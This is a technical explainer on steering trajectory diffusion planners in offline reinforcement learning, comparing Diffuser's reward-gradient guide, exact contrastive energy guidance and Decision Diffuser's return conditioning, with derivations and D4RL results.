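# Reward-gradient guidance and return-conditioned guidance in trajectory diffusion planners

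## Planning by denoising trajectories from recorded data

A trajectory diffusion planner learns from recorded behaviour, such as thousands of runs of a simulated robot, to turn random noise into a plausible sequence of future states and actions. It acts by generating such a sequence and carrying out the start of it. The recordings usually include clumsy runs as well as skilful ones, so a model that imitates them faithfully will also generate clumsy trajectories. Guidance steers the model towards trajectories that collect more reward. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents Diffuser, which uses reward-gradient guidance. It pushes each denoising step along the gradient of a separate network that predicts how much reward a trajectory will collect. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and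 colleagues, 2022) presents Decision Diffuser, which uses return-conditioned guidance. It trains the generating network on trajectories labelled with the reward they collected, then supplies a high label when generating a plan.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from numerical feedback. At time step t the agent is in a state sₜ (for a robot, its joint angles and velocities), takes an action aₜ (the torques on its joints) and receives a reward rₜ, after which the world moves to the state sₜ₊₁. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states, with or without the actions between them, over a fixed number H of steps, the planning horizon. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted:

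R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The value function V(s) is the average return when the agent follows a policy from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy.

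Reinforcement learning agents ordinarily learn by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one in which the algorithm must find the best policy it can from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without any new interaction. Medicine is one of the paper's examples, since it would be unsafe to let a partly trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have records of past treatments.

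Copying the recordings would be fairly safe, but it would not improve on them. Improvement requires some estimate of what would have happened had the agent acted differently, and this is where a learned value function gets into trouble. Q-learning, the classic method, trains a network Q towards the target

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

which is the observed reward plus the best value that the network assigns to any action a′ in the next state s′. The recordings cover only some of the actions possible at s′. For the others the network's output is a guess, too high in some cases and too low in others, and the maximum picks out whichever guess is most inflated. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all worth exactly 0, and the guesses err independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten will average about 1.5. That inflated figure enters the target for the preceding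 state, so the error spreads backwards through the estimates, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

An agent that can act in its environment would soon try the overrated action, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate, but a fixed dataset contains no such trial. Levine and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment by Aviral Kumar and co-workers, who trained a standard algorithm on fixed data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learned policy's return rose at first, then fell sharply as training continued, and a larger dataset did not in general prevent the fall. The usual remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the one that produced the data, which hurts performance when that policy was poor. The problem is still open, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another way of choosing safer actions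 for the update.

Planning with a learned model of the environment has a related problem. Janner and colleagues point out that powerful trajectory optimisers exploit the model's errors, so the plans often look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. A diffusion planner instead learns to imitate whole trajectories by supervised learning, without maximising estimated return during training. Ajay and colleagues argue that their version therefore avoids the risk of distribution shift, the mismatch between the data and what the learned policy goes on to do. That seems right for training, but less clearly so once guidance steers the samples towards higher returns than are usual in the data.

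### Turning noise into a trajectory

Diffuser lays a trajectory out as an array with one column per time step:

```
s₀   s₁   s₂   …   s_{H−1}
a₀   a₁   a₂   …   a_{H−1}
```

Decision Diffuser keeps only the row of states. Each entry is a list of numbers, so the array resembles a narrow image, and image-generation methods can be used with little change. Diffuser's locomotion plans cover 32 steps, and its plans for the largest maze cover 384.

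There are two kinds of time in such a planner, and the notation of Janner and colleagues keeps them apart. A subscript t counts steps of the plan. A superscript i counts steps of noising, from 0 (clean) to N (pure noise). So τⁱ is a whole trajectory at noise level i, τ⁰ or simply τ is a clean one, and sₜⁱ is the state at planning step t in the noisy version. (The exponent in γᵗ remains an ordinary power.)

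Noising involves no learning. Each step shrinks the array slightly and adds Gaussian noise to every entry:

q(τⁱ | τⁱ⁻¹) = 𝒩(√αᵢ τⁱ⁻¹, (1 − αᵢ)I)

Here 𝒩(m, C) is a normal distribution with mean m and covariance C, I is the identity matrix, and αᵢ is a preset number between 0 and 1. Running i such steps together gives a formula that jumps straight to any level:

τⁱ = √ᾱᵢ τ⁰ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) ε, with ε ~ 𝒩(0, I) and ᾱᵢ = α₁α₂⋯αᵢ

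As i grows, ᾱᵢ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the trajectory fades into noise.

The learning lies in the reversal. Ho, Jain and Abbeel, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), developed the training recipe for images. For trajectories it goes as follows. Draw a recorded trajectory τ⁰, a noise level i between 1 and N, and a noise array ε. Mix them by the formula above. Then let a network ε_θ, with weights θ, predict the noise from the mixture, and adjust θ to reduce the average squared error:

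L(θ) = E‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖²

Rewards appear nowhere in this loss. A good prediction of the noise is also a good prediction of the clean trajectory, because rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of it:

τ̂⁰ = (τⁱ − √(1 − ᾱᵢ) ε_θ(τⁱ, i)) / √ᾱᵢ

*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) proves that, at any noise level, minimising one error also minimises the other. Janner and colleagues tried both targets and found that the choice made no substantial difference to control.

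The predicted noise has a second reading, on which all the steering depends. Let pᵢ be the density of noisy trajectories at level i. The score is the gradient ∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ), the direction in which a small change to the array raises its log density fastest. *Which Tokens to Merge?* (2026) describes it as a field of arrows pointing towards likelier data. Noise leads away from the data, so the score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed and its size rescaled:

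∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ) ≈ −ε_θ(τⁱ, i) / √(1 − ᾱᵢ)

To generate a trajectory, the planner fills an array τᴺ with Gaussian noise and then, for i = N down to 1, draws

τⁱ⁻¹ ~ 𝒩(μ_θ(τⁱ, i), Σⁱ)

The covariance Σⁱ follows a preset schedule, and only the mean comes from the network. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives it explicitly:

μ_θ(τⁱ, i) = (1/√αᵢ) · [τⁱ − ((1 − αᵢ)/√(1 − ᾱᵢ)) · ε_θ(τⁱ, i)]

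Substituting the score turns the bracket into τⁱ + (1 − αᵢ)∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ). Each step therefore moves the array slightly toward higher likelihood, undoes the shrinking and adds fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) stresses that such a step is much easier to learn than generating a whole sample at once. Diffuser takes 20 steps for locomotion and 100 for stacking blocks. The result is a sample from the trajectory prior p(τ), the distribution that the model has learned from the data. Without guidance, the sampled trajectory tends to be about as good as the recorded ones.

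### From a sampled plan to an action

A sampled trajectory is useful for control only if it starts at the agent's current state. Diffuser ensures this through inpainting, a technique for filling in missing parts of an image. After every denoising step, the planner replaces the trajectory's first state with the one the agent currently observes. At the next step, the network receives this observed state along with the noisy remainder of the plan, which it adjusts to fit.

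At each step of the control loop, the agent observes its state, samples a plan with that state held fixed, and executes the plan's first action. It then repeats the process from the resulting state. Decision Diffuser's plans contain states but no actions, so it uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the action that leads from the plan's first state to its second. This model is a small network trained on the same recordings.

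Inpainting can also hold other entries fixed. In their maze experiments, Janner and colleagues fixed both the start and the goal and used the model to fill in the route, with no reward gradient. They also did not replan in these experiments, but followed the sampled route to its end. Replanning is slow because each action requires N passes through the network. Adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it again, instead of starting from pure noise, saves time. On one dataset for the walking robot Walker2d, this reduced the number of denoising steps to a tenth of the usual number with only a small loss of performance.

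The planner generates all H columns together so that early states can depend on later ones. If the agent has to be at a door at step 50, the right state at step 1 depends on step 50 as well as on step 0. A dynamics model that predicts the columns one after another would set step 1 before accounting for the door. Step-by-step prediction also accumulates errors over a long horizon, which training on whole trajectories is meant to avoid.

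Diffuser generates all the columns together, but its network uses convolutions along the time axis, so in a single denoising step each column responds mainly to its near neighbours, past and future. One step can therefore make the plan only locally consistent, meaning that each state could follow from the one before. Over many steps, the corrections spread along the array until the whole plan is consistent.

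This allows stitching, the joining of familiar pieces into new routes. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example: an agent with recordings that run from A to B and from B to C can assemble a route from A to C. When Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight paths where they cross. They present this as an illustration, not a measured success rate, but the mechanism is clear: every short stretch of the V resembles something in the data, although the V as a whole does not.

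### Steering as a tilt of the prior

Steering changes how often the different trajectories come out. Janner and colleagues write its general form as

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ)h(τ)

where h(τ) is a non-negative factor that is large for the trajectories one wants. The product, rescaled so that its total probability is 1, is the tilted distribution. The prior p(τ) favours realistic plans and h(τ) favours desirable ones. Because the two are separate, the same prior can serve many tasks in one environment.

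Suppose 90% of trajectories under the prior have a return of 1 and 10% have a return of 3. Tilting the prior by h(τ) = exp(R(τ)) gives the two groups weights of 0.9e ≈ 2.4 and 0.1e³ ≈ 2.0, so the better trajectories rise from 10% of the samples to about 45%. With h(τ) = exp(2R(τ)), they rise to about 86%. Both planners have a guidance weight, ω, that controls the strength of the steering. No value of ω can raise the probability of a trajectory that has zero probability under the prior. However, a learned prior is rarely exactly zero anywhere, so a strong enough tilt can raise the probability of trajectories that the data hardly support.

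Inpainting is the extreme case, in which h is zero unless the fixed entries match their required values. Generating trajectories from a label y fits the same form, with h(τ) = p(y | τ), the probability that τ carries the label, because Bayes' rule gives p(τ | y) ∝ p(τ)p(y | τ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and so

∇ log p̃(τ) = ∇ log p(τ) + ∇ log h(τ)

The denoising network already supplies the first gradient, so steering means adding the second at each denoising step. At noisy levels, the second term becomes the gradient of log E[h(τ⁰) | τⁱ], where the expectation averages h over all the clean trajectories that could have produced the noisy one. Computing this exactly is impractical, so Diffuser approximates the steering term with its return predictor, and Decision Diffuser approximates it with the difference between two outputs of a single network.

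### The D4RL tasks

Much of the evidence on these planners comes from D4RL, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues that pairs recorded datasets with simulators for testing what a method has learned. Four of its task families recur in work on diffusion planning.

| Task family | What the agent has to do | What the recordings hold |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Make a simulated body (Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d) move forward | Runs of a partly trained policy ("medium"), its training history up to that level ("medium-replay"), or a mix with expert runs ("medium-expert") |
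| Maze2D | Bring a ball to a fixed goal in a maze | A controller travelling between random goals |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze, with a reward only at the goal | Walks between various starts and goals |
| Kitchen | Use a robot arm to put household items into a set arrangement | Human demonstrations; some solve the whole task in "partial", none in "mixed" |

The D4RL score puts returns on a common scale:

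score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A random policy scores 0, but what a score of 100 means depends on the task. In locomotion, it is the return of an agent trained by ordinary online reinforcement learning. In Maze2D, it is the return of the controller that collected the data. A planner can beat that controller by taking shorter routes, so scores well above 100 are common. In AntMaze and Kitchen, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. *RAD* (2025) explains that, in practice, researchers report the success rate in AntMaze and the percentage of four subtasks completed in Kitchen.

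Fu and colleagues note that their tasks do not explore randomness in the environment in depth. They also warn that tuning a method's settings in the simulator, as many researchers had done, makes offline performance look better than it would be in real use.

As of late 2026, D4RL is still the default benchmark, although its datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) regenerates its tasks on current software and adds new locomotion datasets, but the new scores are not always comparable with the old ones. Minari's ball maze uses different reference returns from Maze2D. The experts that define a score of 100 in its locomotion data are also stronger than D4RL's, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d, so the same score means a higher return.

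## Steering with the gradient of a learned return predictor

Describing steering as a tilt does not specify which factor h(τ) to use or how to apply it while the plan is still mostly noise. Janner and colleagues take the factor from control as inference, which restates the search for good actions as a probability problem. From this they derive Diffuser's rule, which pushes each denoising step along the gradient of its return predictor, the guide. The rule works well enough that planners still use it in 2026, but its gradient only approximates the one that would produce the tilted distribution.

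### From rewards to a posterior over plans

Control as inference attaches an imaginary yes-or-no variable 𝒪ₜ, the optimality variable, to every time step. It equals 1 with probability

p(𝒪ₜ = 1) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

These unobserved variables are a device for turning rewards into probabilities. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the formula needs rewards that are zero or negative. This is no real restriction, because one can subtract the highest possible reward from every reward, which lowers all returns over a fixed horizon by the same amount.

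Suppose a two-step plan has rewards of −1 and −0.5. The chance that both steps are optimal is e⁻¹ × e⁻⁰·⁵ = e⁻¹·⁵, or about 0.22. For a plan with rewards of −0.2 and −0.1, it is e⁻⁰·³, or about 0.74. The probabilities multiply, so the rewards add up in the exponent. Writing J(τ) for the sum of the rewards and 𝒪 = 1 for "every step is optimal",

p(𝒪 = 1 | τ) = exp(J(τ))

and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of trajectories given that they are optimal:

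p(τ | 𝒪 = 1) ∝ p(τ) exp(J(τ))

This is the tilted distribution with h(τ) = exp(J(τ)). If the two plans above were equally common in the data, the better one would be sampled e¹·² ≈ 3.3 times as often as the worse one. If the worse one were ten times as common, it would still be sampled about three times as often as the better one. A sample from the posterior therefore depends on both how common a plan is in the data and how high its return is, so it is not always the best plan available.

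The derivation uses an undiscounted sum of rewards, but in practice the guide predicts a discounted return with γ = 0.997. Janner and colleagues found that the exact value of γ made little difference above 0.99.

### Shifting the denoising mean

Without guidance, a denoising step draws τⁱ⁻¹ from a normal distribution with mean μ = μ_θ(τⁱ, i) and covariance Σⁱ. Conditioning the same step on optimality gives

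p(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ, 𝒪 = 1) ∝ p(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ) · p(𝒪 = 1 | τⁱ⁻¹)

The first factor is the normal distribution that the denoiser already supplies. The second can have any shape, so the product is usually impossible to sample from directly. Janner and colleagues adopt an approximation from earlier work on diffusion models, which holds when the second factor is smooth. It replaces the logarithm of that factor with a straight line through its value at μ:

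log p(𝒪 = 1 | τⁱ⁻¹) ≈ constant + (τⁱ⁻¹ − μ)ᵀg

where g is the gradient of the logarithm at τⁱ⁻¹ = μ. The logarithm of the normal density is a downward-curving quadratic, −½(τⁱ⁻¹ − μ)ᵀ(Σⁱ)⁻¹(τⁱ⁻¹ − μ), plus a constant. Adding a straight line to a quadratic moves its peak and leaves its curvature alone. Completing the square shows that the peak moves by Σⁱg:

p(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ, 𝒪 = 1) ≈ 𝒩(μ + Σⁱg, Σⁱ)

Guidance therefore shifts the mean of each denoising step but leaves its covariance unchanged. For example, if one entry of the plan has mean 1.0 and variance 0.04, and the log probability of optimality rises by 5 per unit of that entry, the new mean is 1.0 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.2, one standard deviation higher. Because the covariance multiplies the gradient, guidance can move the plan a long way in early steps, when the variance is large, but hardly at all in the last ones.

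Janner and colleagues then set g = ∇J(μ), the gradient of the summed rewards at the mean, and multiply the shift by the guidance weight ω. The derivation corresponds to ω = 1. They used 0.1 for every locomotion dataset except Hopper medium-expert, which needed 0.0001, and they also had to lower the weight for shorter plans, for example to 0.001 for HalfCheetah with a horizon of 4. The derivation doesn't give these values, so ω has to be tuned in practice, and the right value can differ a thousandfold between datasets.

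### The planning loop, line by line

Algorithm 1 of the Diffuser paper puts the pieces together. With ω for the guidance weight and J_φ for the guide, it amounts to this:

```
1  while the task is unfinished:
2      observe the state s; fill τᴺ with Gaussian noise
3      for i = N, …, 1:
4          μ ← μ_θ(τⁱ, i)
5          draw τⁱ⁻¹ from 𝒩(μ + ωΣⁱ∇J_φ(μ), Σⁱ)
6          overwrite the first state of τⁱ⁻¹ with s
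7      carry out the first action of τ⁰
```

Lines 1, 2 and 7 are the control loop described earlier, which makes a new plan for every action. Line 3 loops through the noise levels from highest to lowest.

In line 4, the denoising network predicts the mean of the next plan without using the reward. In line 5, the planner shifts this mean using the guide's gradient at that point, then samples the next, slightly cleaner plan around the shifted mean. Setting ω = 0 reduces line 5 to ordinary sampling from the trajectory prior.

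Line 6 is the inpainting step. It comes after the guided draw because the gradient covers the whole array, including the first state.

The guide therefore adds one evaluation and one gradient to each denoising step. The gradient passes through the guide but not the larger denoising network, which keeps the added computation modest.

### What the guide learns

The guide is a separate network with the structure of the first half of the denoiser, followed by a layer that outputs a single number. Janner and colleagues train it on the same trajectories as the diffusion model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion*, write out the loss:

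L(φ) = E[(R(τ⁰) − J_φ(τⁱ, i))²]

For each training example, the network learns to predict the return R(τ⁰) of a recorded trajectory τ⁰ from a copy of τ⁰ with noise added up to a random level i. The noise is necessary because the network has to guide partly denoised plans, and training only on clean trajectories would give it little basis for predicting their returns.

During planning, the sampler takes the gradient at μ, the denoiser's proposal, rather than at τⁱ, the noisier array from which the step began. The gradient has one entry for every number in the plan. A HalfCheetah state has 17 numbers and an action has 6, so the gradient for a 32-step plan has 736 entries, most of them for states. The guide can therefore shift a future state towards a higher predicted return without shifting the actions needed to reach it. The remaining denoising steps must then make the states and actions consistent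 again.

### Which of Diffuser's results use the gradient

Diffuser's Maze2D scores come from its inpainting experiments, which used no reward gradients. It scored 113.9, 121.5 and 123.0 on the small, medium and large mazes, against 47.4, 34.9 and 58.6 for IQL, a strong offline method that learns value functions. IQL has to learn the value of distant positions from a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, whereas Diffuser is given the goal as part of its plan. Janner and colleagues point out that the other methods also had access to the goal, since it is the only state in the data with a non-zero reward. This answers the objection that Diffuser had extra information, but the comparison still tests inpainting and long-range consistency, so it doesn't show whether guidance from a learned return predictor would have reached the goal.

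The locomotion scores do come from the guide, using the procedure in lines 4 to 6 of the algorithm. They average 77.5, about level with IQL's 77.0, so the wide margins in the mazes do not carry over to the tasks where the return gradient guides planning. Two of the three block-stacking tasks also use gradients, but these come from a classifier for the desired stack and a contact constraint rather than a return predictor.

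Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser as the dynamics model inside conventional optimisers such as model predictive path integral control (MPPI). MPPI tries many random variations on a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome of each with a dynamics model, and averages them with more weight on the better ones. The combination did no better than random. They infer that Diffuser's strength comes from coupling the model with the planning, not from more accurate predictions of what a sequence of actions will do.

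The inference is plausible, although the paper gives no scores or settings for this test. MPPI tries random variations on the actions, and most of these do not appear in the recordings, so the model has little basis for predicting their outcomes. Diffuser generates states and actions together, so it can keep to combinations that resemble the data. The failure might therefore be due as much to the actions MPPI tests as to the model itself. The MPPI scores in the paper's maze results (33.2, 10.2 and 5.1) come from a separate test, in which MPPI had the true dynamics and still could not find a distant goal.

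### The exact gradient at a noisy step

In Diffuser's derivation, the factor that multiplies each denoising step is p(𝒪 = 1 | τⁱ⁻¹), the probability that the clean plan behind a noisy array is optimal. With little discussion, Janner and colleagues write its logarithm as J of the noisy array, as though the array were already clean, and then train a guide on noisy arrays to supply J. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) derives the correct gradient.

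The samples will follow the tilted distribution if every denoising step uses the score of that distribution after noising. Let p̃ᵢ be its density at noise level i, and Z the constant that makes the clean tilted distribution add up to 1. Then

p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) = ∫ q(τⁱ | τ⁰) p(τ⁰) exp(J(τ⁰)) / Z dτ⁰

The product q(τⁱ | τ⁰)p(τ⁰) is the joint probability of a clean trajectory and its noisy version. One can also write it as pᵢ(τⁱ)p(τ⁰ | τⁱ), which allows pᵢ(τⁱ) to come out of the integral:

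p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) = pᵢ(τⁱ) · E[exp(J(τ⁰)) | τⁱ] / Z

Taking logarithms and gradients gives Theorem 3.1 of the paper:

∇ log p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) = ∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ) + ∇ log E[exp(J(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

The denoiser supplies the first term on the right. The second term is the exact guidance, which is the general steering term for noisy plans with exp(J) in place of h.

A guide that minimises squared error learns something else. The best prediction under squared error is always the average of the label given the input, so with enough data and capacity

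J_φ(τⁱ, i) = E[J(τ⁰) | τⁱ]

The difference is the order of operations. Exact guidance exponentiates the returns, averages them and takes the logarithm, while the squared-error guide simply averages the returns. By Jensen's inequality the exact quantity is never the smaller of the two. (Lu and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, and *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the slip. It does no harm to their conclusion, which needs only that the gradients differ.)

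On a clean trajectory there is nothing to average, so the squared-error gradient and the exact gradient agree. Lu and colleagues show that the squared-error gradient is a first-order approximation to the exact one, reasonable when little noise remains and poor near pure noise. This is a drawback for Diffuser because the covariance lets the guide move the plan furthest in the early, noisy steps.

Planning borrowed this method from image generation, where the guide is a classifier trained on noisy images to predict a label such as "arctic fox". A perfect classifier outputs the label's probability averaged over the clean images that might lie behind the noisy one, which is the quantity the theorem requires. Lu and colleagues note that classifier guidance is therefore exact in principle. Diffuser keeps the sampling rule but replaces the classifier with a regression network, so its guidance is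 no longer exact even in principle.

### A plan with two possible endings

Suppose a half-denoised plan will turn into a trajectory with return 5 with probability p, and otherwise into one with return 0. The exact quantity is

log E[exp(J)] = log(1 − p + p·e⁵)

and the squared-error guide learns E[J] = 5p. What steers the plan is how fast each quantity rises as a change to the plan raises p.

| Chance of success p | log E[exp(J)] | Its slope in p | E[J] | Its slope in p |
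|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 59.6 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2.76 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.31 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.90 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 5 |

The usual guide pushes too weakly when the probability of success p is below about 0.19 and too strongly when it is above that. At p = 0.1 it pushes about half as hard as it should, and at p = 0.9 it pushes between four and five times too hard.

The exact slope falls because the tilted distribution depends on ratios. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the weight of a noisy plan, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the weight by only about an eighth. Both changes raise the average return by 0.5.

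Tuning the guidance weight cannot fix this. A weight of about 1.9 would make the push correct at p = 0.1 but more than eight times too strong at p = 0.9. A smaller weight that suits likely successes would barely guide unlikely ones.

With only two endings, both gradients point the same way, since both quantities rise with p. With more endings, the squared-error gradient can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose a noisy plan will almost certainly end with return 0. Moving it left adds 0.10 to the chance of a return of 2, and moving it right adds 0.03 to the chance of a return of 5. The average return rises by 0.20 with the left move and 0.15 with the right, so the squared-error guide pushes the plan left. The average of exp(J) rises by about 0.6 and 4.4 respectively, so exact guidance pushes the plan strongly right. A squared-error guide gives too little weight to rare routes to very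 high returns, which are often what one wants from a planner with mediocre data.

### Contrastive energy prediction

Lu and colleagues also propose a way to learn the exact gradient. They call it contrastive energy prediction, "energy" being their word for the negative of J. The network learns from comparisons within a group of samples. One draws K clean samples τ₁, …, τ_K, adds noise to all of them up to the same level i, and lets a network f_φ assign a number to each noisy version. The loss is

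L(φ) = −E[Σₖ exp(J(τₖ)) · log(exp f_φ(τₖⁱ, i) / Σⱼ exp f_φ(τⱼⁱ, i))]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the share of the group's total that the network assigns to sample k. The factor in front is the sample's target weight under the tilt. This is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, except that the target is a set of weights instead of a single label.

The network receives only the noisy versions, and the same noisy array can come from many clean samples. Over training, the weight in front of the logarithm therefore averages out to E[exp(J(τ⁰)) | τₖⁱ], which is the quantity in the theorem. The loss is lowest when the predicted shares match each average's share of their sum. That makes exp f_φ proportional to E[exp(J(τ⁰)) | τⁱ], with a constant that depends only on the noise level and so vanishes in the gradient of the logarithm. Theorem 3.2 of the paper states that, given unlimited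 data and network capacity and any K above 1, the gradient of f_φ is the exact guidance.

Two noisy plans from the example above have success chances of 0.1 and 0.9. Their average weights are 15.7 and 133.7, so the network should give them shares of about 11% and 89%. It does so when its outputs differ by 2.14, which is the difference between 4.90 and 2.76 in the table. A squared-error guide's outputs would differ by 4.

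The guarantee is weaker in a working planner. The exponential weights can be so large that a single sample with an unusually high J dominates training. Lu and colleagues therefore divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its group. This makes training much more stable but biases the result, and the bias shrinks only as K grows.

Applying the loss to a policy's actions requires comparing several independent actions for the same state, but in a dataset with continuous states each state occurs once, with one action. Lu and colleagues therefore generate 16 or 32 actions per state in advance from a diffusion model of the recorded behaviour, so the guide learns from the model's approximation of the data.

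The exact gradient also needed amplifying on D4RL. A weight of 1 was enough in two-dimensional examples, as the theory predicts, but on D4RL Lu and colleagues tried a range of weights during evaluation and chose values from 2 to 10 for locomotion and from 1 to 4 for AntMaze. They suspect that their network is not expressive enough to represent a steep tilt. With a weight other than 1, the samples no longer follow the distribution in the theorem, and 14 of the 15 reported scores used such a weight. When Fu and colleagues introduced D4RL, they warned against tuning by performance in the simulator, which is how these weights were chosen.

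For the usual guide, multiplying the gradient by ω is the same as multiplying all returns by ω, because multiplying every return by ω also multiplies their average by ω. The two differ for the exact guide. In the two-ending example with p = 0.1, doubling the return from 5 to 10 raises the slope only from 9.4 to 10.0, while doubling the guidance weight raises it to 18.7.

### Results for single actions

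Contrastive guidance scores high on D4RL, averaging 86.6 on nine locomotion datasets and 78.3 on six AntMaze datasets, with a method that generates one action at a time and uses a Q-network. J. Lu and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss by changing only how they trained the guide.

| How the action is steered | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Guide with the usual squared-error loss | 68.0 | 46.4 |
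| Guide that fits exp(J) by squared error | 58.1 | 24.5 |
| No guide: draw 50 actions, keep the one with the highest Q | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| Guide with the contrastive loss | 86.6 | 78.3 |

The gaps of almost 19 points in locomotion and 32 in AntMaze are strong evidence that the squared-error gradient can seriously hurt performance. They may somewhat overstate the harm, because the other settings were the ones used for the contrastive guide, and a squared-error guide might have done better with its own guidance weight.

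Fitting exp(J) by squared error is also exact in theory, since the theorem requires the average of exp(J), but it came last because the exponentials make training unstable. Drawing 50 unguided actions and keeping the best one outperformed both squared-error guides.

None of this transfers automatically to a trajectory planner. A HalfCheetah action has 6 numbers and a Diffuser plan has 736, so a guide for plans has to score a much larger variety of noisy inputs. Whole trajectories are easier in one respect, because the recordings supply as many samples as the comparison needs. But their returns can differ widely. When one return exceeds the others by 10, that sample gets about 22,000 times the weight of each of the others, and the network learns little from the group except which sample was best.

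### Exact guidance for whole plans

In *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested exact guidance on complete plans. Their planners use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, in which a network learns a velocity field that carries noise to data. The target is the same tilted distribution, with the return in the exponent. They tested two versions of the planner on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. The versions differ in how noise is paired with data during training.

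Without guidance, the two versions averaged 55.9 and 54.3. The best gradient approximation raised these averages to 77.7 and 75.8. It estimates the clean plan from the noisy one, applies the return predictor to that estimate, and backpropagates through the generating network, whereas Diffuser's guide scores the noisy plan directly. When a noisy plan could pass an obstacle on either side, however, the estimate averages the two routes and goes straight through the obstacle. In Lu and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, a method of this kind did worse than a squared-error guide.

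Exact guidance did better when Feng and colleagues estimated it by Monte Carlo sampling. Their method draws many plans from the prior and weights each by exp(J) and by how likely it is to have produced the current noisy plan. The weighted average gives the direction to move, without using the gradient of the return predictor. The method averaged 81.0 and 79.4 and was the best on seven of the nine datasets. The predicted returns of its plans also followed the target distribution more closely than those of the other methods. The estimate needs very many samples when J is complicated or the data have many dimensions, and it failed badly on 256 × 256 images.

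A learned version of exact guidance averaged only 67.4 and 72.2, even with the best of several training losses. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the instability of training two networks together, one for the guidance and one for the normalising average the guidance depends on.

For whole plans, using the correct gradient seems to gain about 3.5 points over the best approximation, but that gradient is hard to learn, and the resulting errors lose more than that. Neither paper compares a contrastive guide with a squared-error guide on the same trajectory planner, which would show how much of the 19-point gap for single actions remains for whole plans.

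### The squared-error guide in current planners

Planners from 2025 and 2026 still use the squared-error guide. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) describes the standard method much as Janner and colleagues did, in which a network predicts a trajectory's accumulated reward or value and the network's gradient steers generation. *Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design* (2026) tests several guidance methods in a planner of the same type, where a network estimates the discounted return and the target distribution is p(τ)exp(R(τ)).

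The clearest case is a planner for environments whose physics differ from those in most of the data, such as a simulated robot under altered gravity. In *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite contrastive energy prediction as a way to estimate exact guidance, but they train their own return predictor with ordinary squared error and use its gradient. They do not explain why, though simplicity is a likely reason, since regression needs no groups of samples or exponentials.

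*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Huang, Balim and colleagues, 2025) runs a descendant of Diffuser on a real four-legged robot. This planner shifts each sampled plan after the denoising step, whereas Diffuser shifts the mean before sampling. As in Diffuser, one guide takes a noisy plan and predicts the reward that the clean plan would earn, in this case for keeping the body low. With this guide, the robot lowered its body from 25 to 18 centimetres while walking, although the data contained no transitions between the two heights. A guide for saving energy cut battery use by 20%. An approximate gradient is good enough for adjustments like these.

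Both planners also draw several guided plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted reward. In simulation, Huang and colleagues measured the effects of the gradient and selection separately. For energy use, where lower is better, a single plan scored 0.825 without the gradient and 0.519 with it. Picking the best of 100 plans gave 0.626 without the gradient and 0.482 with it. The gradient alone therefore reduced energy use more than selection alone, but for joint speed the best of 100 unguided plans (0.743) slightly beat one guided plan (0.762). Yang and colleagues found that the return gradient alone helped in some of their environments and not in others, even with selection in place. Selection can make up for an unlucky draw or a gradient step that is too large or too small. It helps less when the return predictor is wrong, because the same predictor ranks the plans.

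## Steering by conditioning on a target return

Decision Diffuser does not use a separate return predictor. During training, its denoising network receives the return as an extra input, so it can learn how trajectories with high returns differ from the rest. The planner then exaggerates this difference. Decision Diffuser also generates only states and leaves the actions to a second network. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) still describes it by these two differences from Diffuser. The two changes are independent, and researchers have tested state-only generation more carefully than return conditioning.

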